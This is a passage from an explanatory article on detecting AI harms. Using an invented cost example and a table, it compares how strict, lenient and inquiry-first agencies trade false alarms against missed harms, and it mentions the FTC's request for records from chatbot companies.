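All six methods would produce many more warnings, most of them wrong. Officials would waste time, companies would pay for precautions nobody needed, and the public might stop listening. Rowe and colleagues accepted more false alarms, setting their model to include too many posts so that it would miss fewer unfamiliar harms.

Whether it is worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harms depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In an invented example, an agency receives 100 warnings about AI in a year, and 10 of them concern harms that will become serious. Each serious harm that the agency misses costs the public €50 million. Each response costs €2 million in officials' time and companies' expenses, whether or not the warning was right, and responding to a warning of a serious harm prevents that harm.

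A strict agency acts only on strong evidence, so it catches four of the 10 harms and responds to five false alarms. A lenient one catches eight and responds to 40 false alarms. A third agency is just as lenient but first spends €0.25 million investigating each of the same 48 warnings, which lets it dismiss 32 of the 40 false alarms.

| Agency | Harms caught, out of 10 | Full responses to false alarms | Cost of inquiries and responses | Cost of missed harms | Total |
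|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 5 | €18 million | €300 million | €318 million |
| Lenient | 8 | 40 | €96 million | €100 million | €196 million |
| Lenient, with an inquiry first | 8 | 8 | €44 million | €100 million | €144 million |

The lenient agency is wrong five times out of six but still does better than the strict one, because a missed harm costs 25 times as much as a needless response. It makes 39 more responses than the strict agency and prevents four more harms, which would have cost €200 million in total. It therefore comes out ahead only if a response costs less than about €5.1 million. If responses prevented only half of the damage, a response would have to cost less than about €2.6 million.

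The inquiry helps only if it is reliable. If it wrongly dismissed one of the eight real harms, the third agency's total would rise to €192 million, almost eliminating its advantage over the second. An inquiry that relied on a company's own summary could easily make that mistake.

Some drawbacks are harder to express in euros. An agency with 40 staff could not investigate 48 warnings properly, and a frightening false alarm can draw attention away from a common harm, as worry about strangers did with bullying in 2008. A false alarm also does much more damage when the response is a ban, which may take a useful tutor or a valued companion away from people it was not hurting. Asking for records does far less damage. The FTC did this when it ordered seven chatbot companies to provide records, without restricting what they sold.
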